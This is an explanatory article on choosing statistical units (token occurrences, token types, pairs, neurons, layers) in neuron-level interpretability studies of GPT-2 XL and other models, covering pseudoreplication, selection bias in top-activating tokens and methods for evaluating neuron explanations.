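# Tokens or neurons as the statistical unit in neuron-level studies of language models

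## What are the units in a study of a language model's neurons?

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. Many thousands of small units called neurons do part of this computation. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, sometimes examine neurons individually. They ask which words raise a neuron's output, whether those words have anything in common, and how many neurons behave the same way. Answering these questions takes statistics, so researchers have to choose what to count, such as the words that activate one neuron or the neurons in one part of the network. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology of AI*, counted both in a study of the model GPT-2 XL, and named the two levels "micro" and "macro".

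### From a text to a table of activations

Before a language model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. Each entry is a token type, and each appearance of an entry in a text is a token occurrence. The sentence "the tea was cold but the tea was free" contains two occurrences of the type "tea".

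The model represents every occurrence as a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL, and passes the vectors through a stack of 48 layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention mixes information from earlier positions in the text into the vector at the current position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network) then works on each position separately. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write its output for an incoming vector x as

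MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where training sets the matrices W and the vectors b, and σ is a function that acts on each number separately. A neuron corresponds to one row of W_in. It multiplies the numbers in x by its own weights, sums the products, adds its own constant, and passes the total z through σ. The result is the neuron's activation at that token. GPT-2 uses a function called GeLU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A total of 2 therefore gives an activation of 1.95, a total of 0 gives 0, and a total of −1 gives −0.16. By the convention that Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, adopt, a neuron has fired when its activation is positive.

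Attention mixes context into x before x reaches the MLP, so the same token type usually produces a different activation in each text.

Running the model over a collection of texts fills a table with one row for each token occurrence and one column for each neuron. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer and 307,200 in total, and OpenAI released automatically written explanations for all of them with *language models can explain neurons in language models*. There can be far more rows than columns. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens, which makes nearly ten trillion cells for the 98,304 neurons of GPT-2 medium.

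### The ladder of possible units

The smallest unit a study could count is a single cell of the table, which is one neuron at one position in one text. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), for example, count cells in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They look for circuits, which are small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. They treat the same neuron at different positions as different components, so a neuron that matters at three positions adds three to the size of a circuit.

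Most studies of what a neuron responds to combine cells into something larger. Take an invented neuron, A, and six token types that each occur three times:

| Token type | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| rum | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| milk | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| fog | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| desk | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| oak | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

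Averaging over contexts already aggregates the data, reducing the table's eighteen numbers to the six in the last column. The variation it discards may be incidental, or it may be what distinguishes the neuron. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that activates almost exactly when the *previous* token contains a comma. If its activations were averaged by current token, it would appear to respond to whichever words tend to follow commas. Pichat and colleagues keep, for each neuron, the 100 token types with the highest average activation (its "core-tokens"). They note that such averages are less sensitive to context, which they consider partly an advantage and partly a limitation.

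A pair of tokens is a different sort of unit because it has properties that neither token has alone. One is cosine similarity, which researchers use as a stand-in for closeness of meaning. It is the dot product of the two tokens' vectors divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. The six types above form fifteen pairs, or five counting only neighbours in the order of activation (tea with rum, rum with milk, and so on).

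The units above the token are the neuron, the layer, the training run and the model. The training run matters as a unit because training starts from random weights, so the same design trained twice on the same data ends up with different neurons.

| Unit | One observation | Example of a count |
|---|---|---|
| Token occurrence | one appearance in a text | 100 million (Gurnee and colleagues) |
| Token type | one vocabulary entry, averaged over contexts | 100 per neuron (Pichat and colleagues) |
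| Pair of tokens | two neighbours in order of activation | 99 per neuron, from those 100 types |
| Neuron | one column of the table | 6,400 per layer of GPT-2 XL |
| Layer | all the neurons at one depth | 48 in GPT-2 XL |
| Training run | one network from one random start | 5 (Gurnee and colleagues) |
| Model | one design and size | 3 (Gurnee and colleagues) |

Researchers can also distinguish between checkpoints, which are states of a network saved partway through training. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) index each column of activations by neuron, model and checkpoint. They compare three checkpoints in each of five training runs.

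### Observation, analysis and test on one neuron

The unit of observation is the thing a researcher measures, and the unit of analysis is the thing that enters the statistical test as one case. Parsons, Teare and Sitch (2018), in *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research*, add the experimental unit, the smallest thing that an experimenter can assign independently to a treatment. They note that all three coincide only when each experimental unit yields a single observation. Reading activations involves no treatment, so a looser definition fits most neuron studies better. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, uses the smallest entity that the researcher independently sampled or manipulated. In an example from Lin that is close to the table above, a researcher runs a model twenty times and averages the results, which makes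 the model the unit of analysis despite the twenty observations. For neuron A, the unit of observation is the token occurrence, and if the test uses the means, the unit of analysis is the token type.

Suppose the question is whether neuron A responds more strongly to drinks than to other things. The six types are the sample, and the population is the larger set that the conclusion is meant to cover, perhaps all the common nouns in the vocabulary. Six types drawn at random from those nouns would represent them, though only roughly because there are so few, whereas hand-picked types would not represent any particular population. A study that measures all 6,400 neurons in a layer covers the whole layer, so a test over those neurons must be about a larger population, such as the neurons that another training run might have produced.

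The null hypothesis is that there is no effect, which here means that being a drink has nothing to do with the activation. Any three of the six means were then equally likely to belong to the drinks. There are 20 ways to choose three types out of six, and only one gives the drinks the three highest means, as in the table. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true, which here is 1/20, or 0.05. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

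The effect size measures how large the difference is. The drinks average 2.1 and the other types 0.7, a difference of 1.4 units of activation. The effect size and the p-value can change independently. If each of the three drinks had exceeded the other types by only 0.01 units, the effect size would be close to zero, but the p-value would still be 0.05.

Changing the unit of analysis can also change the p-value. If the eighteen occurrences are counted separately, nine for drinks and nine for the rest, there are 48,620 ways to divide them, and only seven give a difference as large as the observed one. The p-value drops from 0.05 to about 0.00014, even though the neuron, the averages and the effect size are the same. But the question was about drinks as a class of words, and two more occurrences of "tea" mostly add information about "tea". Counting correlated measurements as if they were independent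 observations is an error that statisticians call pseudoreplication.

Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, illustrate the same point with the hypothesis that male mice have heavier brains than female mice. Weighing one male and one female brain five times each gives ten data points, as does weighing five male and five female brains once each. The first design cannot test the hypothesis because it includes only one animal of each sex. Similarly, a study of a layer that recorded neuron A at another million tokens would gain data points but no more neurons.

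### Nested and crossed data

Whether units are nested or crossed determines which measurements are likely to resemble each other. Data are nested when each lower unit belongs to exactly one higher unit. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* (Harrison, Donaldson and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of birds that never leave their own woodland, so each female is nested in one woodland. If the researcher returns for five years, years are crossed with woodlands, because every woodland is measured in every year. In a language model, neurons are nested in layers, layers in training runs, and token occurrences in token types.

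Tokens and neurons are crossed, since every neuron in a layer gives a number at every token. They stand to each other as people and questions do in a test that everyone takes, which is the case that *Fitting Linear Mixed-Effects Models using lme4* (2014), the description of a widely used statistics package, cites for fully crossed factors. *Nutri-Score and Nutrition Facts Panel through the Eyes of the Consumer*, a study in which all participants rated the same 20 food products, spells out the consequence: scores from one participant tend to resemble each other, and so do scores for one product. A simple way to write this for activations is

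activation = overall mean + token part + neuron part + remainder

where the token part is shared by every neuron that reads the token, and the neuron part by every token that the neuron reads.

Tokens and neurons are still crossed when each neuron has its own list of top tokens, though this is harder to see. Neuron A's list begins with tea, rum and milk. Another invented neuron, B, might have milk, snow and paper. "Milk" is the same vocabulary entry on both lists, with the same vector and the same similarity to every other token, so tokens are not nested within neurons even though each list belongs to a single neuron. Such overlaps cannot be rare. In one layer of GPT-2 XL, 6,400 neurons with 100 core-tokens each have 640,000 places to fill from 50,257 token types, so the average type must appear on almost 13 lists.

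Two groupings can be crossed even when some combinations of their units are never observed. In *Emotion recognition and extraversion of medical students*, each simulated patient (an actor playing a patient) rated only some of the students, but the researchers still modelled students and patients as crossed, because a strict patient lowers the score of every student they rate. Harrison and colleagues recommend tabulating the observations by both groupings to see whether they are crossed, and giving every distinct unit its own label. Top-token lists carry the opposite risk of giving one unit several labels. If a data file records the same token as "token 3 of neuron A" and "token 1 of neuron B", it hides the crossing between tokens and neurons.

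### What each test can support

A test with tokens as its cases supports a conclusion about one neuron, while a test with neurons as its cases supports a conclusion about their layer, such as that more than half of its neurons have some property. Gurnee and colleagues work at both levels. To find neurons that recur across training runs, they correlated each neuron's activations on 100 million tokens with those of neurons in other runs. They then counted the neurons whose best correlations exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5 on average, and found 1,253 out of 98,304 in one GPT-2 medium network. More text would make each correlation more precise but would not increase the number of neurons tested.

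A conclusion about one neuron does not establish a conclusion about its layer, or the reverse, without further assumptions. The result for neuron A, however small its p-value, comes from a sample of one neuron. To extend it to the layer, a researcher must either assume that the layer's neurons are much alike or test enough of them, chosen without regard to the outcome. Similarly, a finding that most but not all neurons in the layer respond more to drinks does not establish that neuron B does. Parsons and colleagues make the corresponding point about maize plants that compete in crowded growth rooms, where a comparison of rooms supports conclusions about the rooms but not necessarily about the individual plants.

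### What a study counts and what carries meaning

The word "unit" has another use in this literature, which causes confusion. Pichat and colleagues call the neuron their "unit of observation" in their introduction, and take tokens and then neurons as "statistical units" in their methods. In their discussion, they report the view that the neuron may not be the right "unit of analysis". That last phrase refers to the explanatory unit, the part of the network that carries a meaning a person could state, and not to sample size.

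Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated kinds of input, raise doubts about using the neuron as the unit. One neuron in the GPT-2 XL data has "whiskey", "tobacco", "Croatia" and "Denmark" among its core-tokens. Feldhus and Kopf regard polysemanticity as a fundamental challenge to the neuron as a unit of interpretation, and many researchers prefer features, which are directions that run across many neurons. The question has become less settled, because Arora and colleagues recovered nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons, which is about as compact an account as learned features gave.

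The statistics do not depend on how that debate ends. A researcher can validly estimate what share of a layer's neurons has some property even if none of those neurons has a meaning that can be put into words. And even if neuron A does detect drinks, eighteen occurrences of six words are a sample of only six words.

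## How did the GPT-2 XL studies use tokens and neurons as units?

Michael Pichat, a psychology lecturer and the founder of Neocognition, leads the GPT-2 XL studies with colleagues from that organisation. They started from an old dispute in cognitive psychology about whether people categorise things by similarity, and applied it to language models by treating each neuron as a category. A token's average activation measures how fully it belongs to the category, and the cosine similarity of two tokens measures how much they resemble each other. The group asked whether tokens that belong to a neuron's category to about the same degree also resemble each other.

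The studies used activations from the data that OpenAI had released with its neuron explanations. To keep the work manageable, they used only the first two of the model's 48 layers (layers 0 and 1).

### Micro and macro

In the first study, from October 2024, Pichat and colleagues named two kinds of statistical unit. Their "micro" investigations examine one neuron at a time and use its 100 core-tokens as units, while their "macro" investigations examine a whole layer and use its 6,400 neurons. They applied several tests at the micro level, including linear regression and rank correlation, but only the chi-square goodness-of-fit test at the macro level. They describe its purpose as inferring whether micro phenomena are significant across the layer. They add that a study of all 48 layers would also have used layers as units and could have generalised its findings to the entire model.

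Tokens and neurons are the units in two steps of one procedure. The first step uses each neuron's tokens to find a result for that neuron, such as a rising or falling trend. The second step tests the layer, counting each neuron's result as a single case.

Pichat and colleagues chose 100 tokens in reaction to OpenAI's method, which explained each neuron from the few text passages that activated it most. They considered this too narrow because a neuron's strongest tokens may all come from one small part of what it responds to, so an explanation based on them could describe a subcategory and miss the rest. They also did not want to go far down the ranking, because tokens that barely activate a neuron hardly belong to its category, and they did not expect such tokens to resemble each other except by chance. Neither is a reason to choose 100 over, say, 50 or 200.

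### From core-tokens to pairs

The researchers pair each core-token with the next one up in average activation, which gives 99 of the 4,950 pairs that 100 tokens could form. In neuron 113 of layer 1, for example, "Denmark", "vanilla" and "Switzerland" are consecutive, with activations of about 2.25, so they form two pairs, "Denmark" with "vanilla" and "vanilla" with "Switzerland". The October study names tokens as the micro units, but most of its micro tests use these pairs as cases.

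Pichat and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of the two tokens' embeddings in each pair. These embeddings are the vectors that represent vocabulary entries before any layer has processed them. They preferred GPT-2 XL's own embeddings, to avoid judging its tokens by another model's way of dividing up meaning, but checked the results with three publicly available embedding models. The average similarity of successive core-tokens was 0.38 in layer 0 and 0.42 in layer 1 with GPT-2 XL's embeddings, and between 0.53 and 0.59 with the others. The values also varied less with the other models. Pichat and colleagues suggest that part of the difference arises because many of the tokens are fragments from GPT-2's vocabulary, such as "kinderg", and the other models may split words at different points. They therefore regard the GPT-2 XL values as the most reliable.

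The October study examined the similarities of such pairs, including some with almost identical activations, and concluded that pairs with similar activations do not generally have similar meanings.

### The tests of categorical convergence

A month later, Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, asked whether that conclusion holds at every level of activation. They hypothesised a "categorical convergence", in which successive core-tokens become more similar as their activations rise.

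For each neuron, Pichat and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the similarity of a pair of tokens from the activation of the first token. In layer 0, the slope was statistically significant in 34.45% of neurons. The test requires the residuals, the distances between the data and the line, to be normally distributed. By one of three checks, the residuals met this requirement in only 61.97% of neurons. The researchers concluded that a linear model suited the data poorly and that the regression results were not very reliable.

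They found more of interest "when changing the scale of statistical units (i.e., moving from tokens to neurons)". The average slope in layer 0 was small, a rise of 0.06 in cosine similarity per unit of activation, but it was positive in 79.59% of neurons. Here the chi-square test comes in. If activation had nothing to do with similarity, about half of the 6,400 slopes would be positive by chance, or 3,200. The published share corresponds to 5,094. The test squares the gap between each observed and expected count, divides by the expected count, and adds the results:

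χ² = (5,094 − 3,200)² / 3,200 + (1,306 − 3,200)² / 3,200 ≈ 2,242

With two categories, any chi-squared value above 3.84 gives a p-value below 0.05. Pichat and colleagues report a p-value of 0.000. The chi-squared value of 2,242 follows from their percentage if the 6,400 neurons are treated as independent observations.

Because of the doubts about the regression, they repeated the analysis with Spearman's rho, a correlation that uses only the order of the values. It is 1 when similarity always rises with activation and 0 when there is no trend. Within each neuron, they also compared the 21 pairs with the lowest activations to the 21 with the highest, using the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all 42 similarities together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They measured the effect size with Cliff's delta, which compares every high-activation pair with every low-activation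 pair. It is the share of comparisons in which the high-activation pair is more similar, minus the share in which it is less similar.

| Test within each neuron | Layer | Average effect | Neurons significant at 0.05 | Neurons in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0 | slope 0.06 | 34.45% | 79.59% |
| Linear regression | 1 | slope 0.04 | 45.31% | 85.23% |
| Spearman's rho | 0 | rho 0.10 | 32.52% | 74.45% |
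| Spearman's rho | 1 | rho 0.13 | 39.80% | 80.58% |
| Lowest against highest 21 pairs | 0 | delta 0.17 | 30.34% | 76.17% |
| Lowest against highest 21 pairs | 1 | delta 0.21 | 36.52% | 82.31% |

In every row, most neurons show an effect in the predicted direction, but fewer than half show a significant one when tested individually. All six shares in the last column were significant in the chi-square test.

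The three other embedding models gave similar results. Between 77% and 85% of neurons had a positive slope or a positive rho, depending on the layer and the model, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-2 XL's embeddings. The neurons, core-tokens and activations were the same each time, so these results don't count as three replications.

### How the two levels can differ

The results in the table are compatible because a neuron has to meet different requirements at the two levels. To pass its own test, a neuron must show a trend too strong to attribute to chance in 99 pairs. By the usual formula, which treats the pairs as independent, this requires a Spearman's rho of about 0.20 in either direction, twice the layer 0 average. The comparison of two groups of 21 similarly requires a delta of about 0.35, also twice the layer 0 average.

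At the macro level, a neuron counts if its rho or slope is above zero, so a rho of 0.01 counts as much as one of 0.50. In layer 0, about 2,205 neurons had a significant slope and 5,094 had a positive one, so at least 2,889 of the positive slopes were not significant. The true number may be higher, because the regression test also detects negative slopes and some of the 2,205 neurons may show the opposite of convergence.

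With 6,400 cases, the chi-square test can also detect very slight departures from an even split. Under the same assumption of independence, 3,279 positive slopes, or 51.2%, would have been significant. The p-value is therefore a poor guide to how strong the convergence is, and the average similarities are more useful. In layer 0 they were 0.364 for the 21 least activated pairs and 0.417 for the 21 most activated, and in layer 1 they were 0.393 and 0.459. Within a typical neuron, the similarities have a standard deviation of 0.16, so the differences are about a third of a standard deviation in layer 0 and two fifths in layer 1. A delta of 0.17 means that, ties aside, the more highly activated of two pairs is also the more similar one in about 58.5% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance.

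For another test in the November study, Pichat and colleagues took the pairs whose similarity was unusually low for their neuron, pooled them across the layer, and sorted them into quarters by activation. If activation made no difference, each quarter would hold the same number of pairs. In layer 0, the quarter with the lowest activations held 357 and the quarter with the highest held 144. In layer 1, the counts were 367 and 177. The chi-square test on these counts treats pairs from many different neurons as its cases, so it is neither a test of one neuron nor a test with neurons as units.

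It also depends on a small share of the layer's neurons. Layer 0 had 1,057 such pairs, so at least 5,343 of its 6,400 neurons contributed none. Defining low similarity more loosely, as the bottom tenth of each neuron's own range, lets every neuron contribute, because its least similar pair always qualifies. The counts still fell as activation rose, but less steeply, from 9,040 to 6,152 in layer 0 and from 9,650 to 6,455 in layer 1.

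### The proposed mechanism

Pichat and colleagues offer one explanation for both the October and November findings. A neuron adds up weighted inputs, which they regard as subcategories supplied by "precursor" neurons in the layer below. A token can reach a moderate activation by belonging to just one subcategory, so two tokens with the same moderate activation may belong to different subcategories and have little in common.

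On this account, a very high activation requires several subcategories to contribute at once. The token must lie where their meanings overlap, so the top-ranked tokens resemble each other. *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two precursor categories, weapons and kitchen utensils, which overlap in "knife", "cleaver" and "mortar".

On this account, one would also expect weak results in individual neurons, for three reasons. First, all 100 core-tokens activate their neuron strongly, so the "low" group is low only by comparison. Pichat and colleagues expect that a group from outside the core-tokens would show a much larger contrast. Second, they believe that the rise in similarity is concentrated among the highest activations, so a straight line or a rank correlation over all 99 pairs would dilute it. They argue that an exponential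 curve would fit better, based on a graph of similarities averaged over neurons. Third, they cite other researchers' observation that neurons often seem to have a single meaning when one looks only at their top tokens, and several meanings further down. On this reading, convergence is a general tendency of the neurons in both layers, but 99 pairs are too few to reveal it in most individual neurons.

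The convergence tests are compatible with that reading, but they provide little evidence for the mechanism because none of them involves a precursor neuron. Layer 0 has no precursor neurons, since no MLP layer comes before it, yet its convergence is only somewhat weaker than layer 1's. The explanation can cover layer 0 only if the dimensions of its input vectors act as the subcategories instead.

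### Later studies by the same group

The group next studied the connections between the two layers in *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?* (December 2024), which used the terms "local-level" and "global-level" for its tests instead of "micro" and "macro". The group predicted that a core-token of a layer 1 neuron would have a higher activation in that neuron if more of the neuron's precursors also had it as a core-token. At the local level, the correlation was positive in 99.45% of the 6,400 neurons and significant in 99.40%, so the results for individual neurons matched the result for the layer. The global-level test pooled up to 6.4 million combinations of neuron, precursor and core-token, whereas the "macro" test had used neurons as its cases.

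The 2025 papers treat convergence as an established result and build on it. *The Process of Categorical Clipping at the Core of the Genesis* (Pichat, Pogrund et al., 2025) examines which of a precursor's tokens a neuron in the next layer takes over. *Intra-neuronal attention within language models Relationships between activation and semantics* (Pichat, Pogrund et al., 2025) looks for a match between ranges of activation and groups of similar tokens. It finds one only among very highly activated tokens and calls it "tenuous".

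Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, came closest to testing the proposed mechanism. For each neuron, they clustered the core-tokens it shares with its main precursors and measured how similar each of its 100 core-tokens is to those clusters. The ten most activated core-tokens were closer to the clusters than the ten least activated in 78.01% of neurons, but the difference was significant in only 22.80%. The pattern across neurons was therefore again stronger than the results within individual neurons. The test covered 614 neurons of layer 1, less than a tenth of the layer, selected for having enough sufficiently large clusters.

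The average difference in similarity was 0.027, and part of it could come from the measure itself. Pichat and colleagues define the score as a token's average similarity to all members of a cluster, which would include the token itself if it is a member. In a cluster of six tokens with similarities of 0.40 to one another, counting itself would raise a member's score from 0.40 to 0.50. Highly activated tokens tend to belong to more clusters, according to the group's December results, so their scores would be raised this way more often.

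No independent group appears to have repeated the convergence tests. The follow-up studies reuse OpenAI's activations from layers 0 and 1, so they have not shown whether convergence occurs in the other 46 layers or in another model.

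## What do a neuron's most activating tokens show about that neuron?

The 100 core-tokens of a GPT-2 XL neuron are 0.2% of the model's 50,257 token types. Researchers chose them for their high activations, so they are not a random sample of those types. They represent the top of the neuron's activation range in one collection of texts, and a test that uses them as its cases applies to that part of the range.

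A study might claim that a neuron "responds to drinks" because 90 of its 100 most activating tokens name drinks. This list shows that most of the neuron's strongest responses are to drinks. It doesn't show that most drinks activate the neuron strongly, because the vocabulary may contain many other drinks that leave it near zero, and none of them would appear on the list.

### How selection changes a correlation

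Suppose that people rate eight words from 0 to 10 for how closely they relate to drinking, and that an invented neuron, C, has these average activations:

| Token type | Average activation | Relation to drinking |
|---|---|---|
| wine | 3.2 | 8 |
| tea | 2.8 | 10 |
| cup | 2.4 | 7 |
| juice | 2.0 | 9 |
| soup | 1.6 | 4 |
| plate | 1.2 | 3 |
| chair | 0.8 | 0 |
| rain | 0.4 | 1 |

The correlation between activation and rating is 0.90 across all eight types but exactly 0 among the four most activating. A researcher who had only those four would conclude that the strength of neuron C's response is unrelated to drinking.

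Some drop was bound to occur. Selection cut the standard deviation of the activations from 0.92 to 0.45, which leaves less room for a trend to stand out from the scatter around it. If the relation is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, a standard formula predicts the new correlation from the old one, r, and from u, the new standard deviation of the activations divided by the old:

r_selected = r u / √(1 − r² + r² u²)

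For neuron C, u is 0.49 and the formula gives 0.70, so the rest of the drop has another cause. Four words may be too few to show a real trend, or the ratings may level off once the activation exceeds about 2.

Selection can also strengthen a correlation. If similarity rises only among a neuron's highest activations, as Pichat and colleagues suspect, then core-tokens would show a stronger trend than the whole vocabulary. The correlation across the neurons' whole range could therefore be higher or lower than their average rho of 0.10 in layer 0. A fitted slope is less sensitive to selection, because when the relation is linear, selecting cases by activation makes the slope less precise but does not bias it.

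### How OpenAI scored its explanations

The project that supplied the GPT-2 XL data shows how much a result can depend on the choice of text. OpenAI ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through the model and found the five excerpts with the highest activations for each neuron (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*). GPT-4, a much larger model, received those excerpts with the activation at every token and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on excerpts not used to write it. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

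OpenAI computed this score on ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give two reasons for mixing them. First, neurons activate rarely, so random text contains few activations to predict. Second, a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation that covers everything it responds to, and OpenAI wanted to know how well the method would work if researchers solved that problem.

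Scores on this top-and-random text were higher than the generally low scores on random text, but they were still not high, averaging 0.147 for layer 10. When Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on 480 randomly chosen neurons, with a weaker model as the simulator, the average was 0.12. They also retested neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's own run, and these averaged only 0.23. The weaker simulator may explain part of that drop, but selection probably contributed too, because neurons chosen for their high scores include some that scored high by luck.

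### One BERT neuron with several apparent meanings

A top list also depends on the collection of texts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the ten sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, a Google language model. Their "neurons" are the 768 numbers with which BERT's final layer represents a whole sentence. These differ from the MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, but the selection works the same way.

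Neuron 221 responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of song titles in a dataset of Quora questions. Its top examples from Wikipedia were sentences that began with dates and described historical events. Its top examples from a collection of novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have found a single clear concept, but which concept would have depended on the dataset.

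Bolukbasi and colleagues then had two annotators look for patterns in the top sentences of 25 randomly chosen neurons and in random sets of sentences, without telling them which were which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' lists and in 14% of the random sets. Across four datasets, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. Patterns were about as common for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 numbers, appearing in 82% of their lists. A coherent top list is therefore weak evidence that the neuron itself stands for a concept.

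The researchers attribute the illusion largely to the geometry of BERT's vector space. BERT gives similar vectors to similar sentences, and each dataset fills its own region of the space. The sentences in a dataset that lie furthest in a given direction often come from one neighbourhood, so they resemble each other. In another dataset, the furthest sentences come from a different neighbourhood. In 62% of the comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of the top ten activations did not overlap, so the strongest activations in one dataset were only moderate by the standard of the other.

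A neuron's apparent meaning can also change within a single dataset, between its strongest activations and its weaker ones. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* similarly argues that, in deep networks in general, labels based on extreme activations are a good approximation for many purposes but miss information about the rest of the range.

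### Recall, precision and correlation

An explanation can be too narrow or too broad, and top inputs reveal only the first fault. Here, neuron C counts as active when its activation is at least 2.0, as it is for wine, tea, cup and juice. *Recall* is the share of active types that the explanation covers, and *precision* is the share of covered types that are active. The last column gives the correlation between the neuron's activations and a label that is 1 for the types the explanation covers and 0 for the others.

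| Explanation | Types it covers | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot drinks | tea | 0.25 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Drinks | wine, tea, juice | 0.75 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Drinks and cups | wine, tea, cup, juice | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Food, drink and tableware | wine, tea, cup, juice, soup, plate | 1 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

People who saw only the four top types would find that "drinks and cups" and "food, drink and tableware" fit equally well. They would have to look at "soup" and "plate" to discover that the second is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this is a general problem with looking only at highly activating inputs. Perhaps the most common way to evaluate an explanation is to show people such inputs and ask whether the explanation describes them, which is mathematically the same as measuring recall.

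OpenAI's mixture of top and random text has nearly the same weakness. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" and an explanation that claims "2000 and 2001". If a test uses both years equally, the explanation's precision is 0.5. But if one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does, so the error will almost always go unnoticed.

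Huang and colleagues therefore tested for both kinds of error. They drew 300 explanations from the roughly 1,700 that OpenAI's method had scored at 0.8 or more, the top 0.6% of GPT-2 XL's neurons. For each explanation, a language model wrote sentences containing words that the explanation covers, and the researchers collected other sentences in which the neuron activated. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall averaged 0.50. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" activated for "Wednesday" in one sentence but not for "Thursday" in another, and it activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

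Huang and colleagues' audit counted any activation above zero, however weak, so some of the missed cases may be faint responses that an explanation of the strongest ones would not be expected to cover. They also found a correlation of −0.1 between OpenAI's scores and their own combined measure of precision and recall. Every explanation in the audit had scored at least 0.8, and a correlation over such a narrow range doesn't show that the scores are uninformative across all 307,200 neurons.

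Oikarinen and colleagues turned the two kinds of error into sanity checks, which they applied to 18 metrics on vision and language models. They started from a label that fits a neuron well. In the missing-labels check, they erased half of its positive cases at random, to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. In the extra-labels check, they added false positive cases at random until the total had doubled, to imitate one that is too broad. A reliable metric should give a lower score both times. Its score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons, in experiments on real neurons and in simulations of ideal ones. The experiments gave these results:

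| Metric | Neurons whose score fell with labels missing | Neurons whose score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, uniform sampling | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Correlation was one of only five metrics to pass, and only when every input was equally likely to be selected. For the top-and-random version, Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the most activating 0.2% and 25 at random. The top 0.2% made up at least half of the sample, or 250 times its true share, so false labels on other inputs had little influence. EleutherAI, a research group that works on automated explanations, warns that this bias towards recall gets worse as researchers study units that respond to rarer and more specific things.

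### Sampling the whole range

Random sampling avoids the bias but is expensive when people have to supply the labels. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Beyond Top Activations* that labelling 50,000 images costs about $600 for a single pair of neuron and explanation. A small random sample is cheaper but may contain very few examples of a rare concept.

Their solution is importance sampling, which selects informative inputs more often and then corrects for this. An input is informative if its activation and its label are both far from their averages, because such inputs contribute most to the correlation. The true labels are not yet known, so they use SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to get rough estimates with little compute. They spread a fifth of the selection probability evenly across all inputs so that each has some chance of selection. They then weight each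 result by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability, so an input with ten times its normal chance of selection counts one tenth as much. OpenAI's mixture of top-activating and random text has no such correction.

The raters also misjudged whether a concept was present about 23% of the time. If a concept appears in one image out of 100, such a rater would mislabel about 23 images and might miss the one that shows the concept. *Beyond Top Activations* therefore uses Bayes' rule to combine several ratings with SigLIP's estimate, taking into account how reliable each rating is and how likely the concept was beforehand.

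Importance sampling reduced the number of inputs about 13-fold, and the researchers' method of handling ratings reduced the number of ratings about threefold. Together they cut the cost of a study of 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs from about $90,000 to $2,160, with 180 images per pair and three raters per image. The cheaper study is moderately less precise, and the researchers expected an error of 20% to 25% in each correlation.

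The best of five explanation methods reached an average correlation of only about 0.2, and it was the only one designed to explain the whole range of activations. Methods that use large language models to describe the top inputs did no better than simpler ones.

*Beyond Top Activations* covers only vision networks, but part of its approach should carry over to text. Its supplement reports that choosing inputs by activation alone, without SigLIP's predictions, was still much more efficient than uniform sampling. Researchers who study language models already have the activation at every token, so they could choose tokens this way with almost no extra computation.

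### Dependence among one neuron's tokens

A sample that covers the whole range can still give a misleading p-value, because the usual formulas assume independent cases. The 99 pairs in the convergence tests are not independent, since every core-token except the first and the last belongs to two of them. If a fragment such as "kinderg" has little similarity to anything, it lowers the values of both its pairs.

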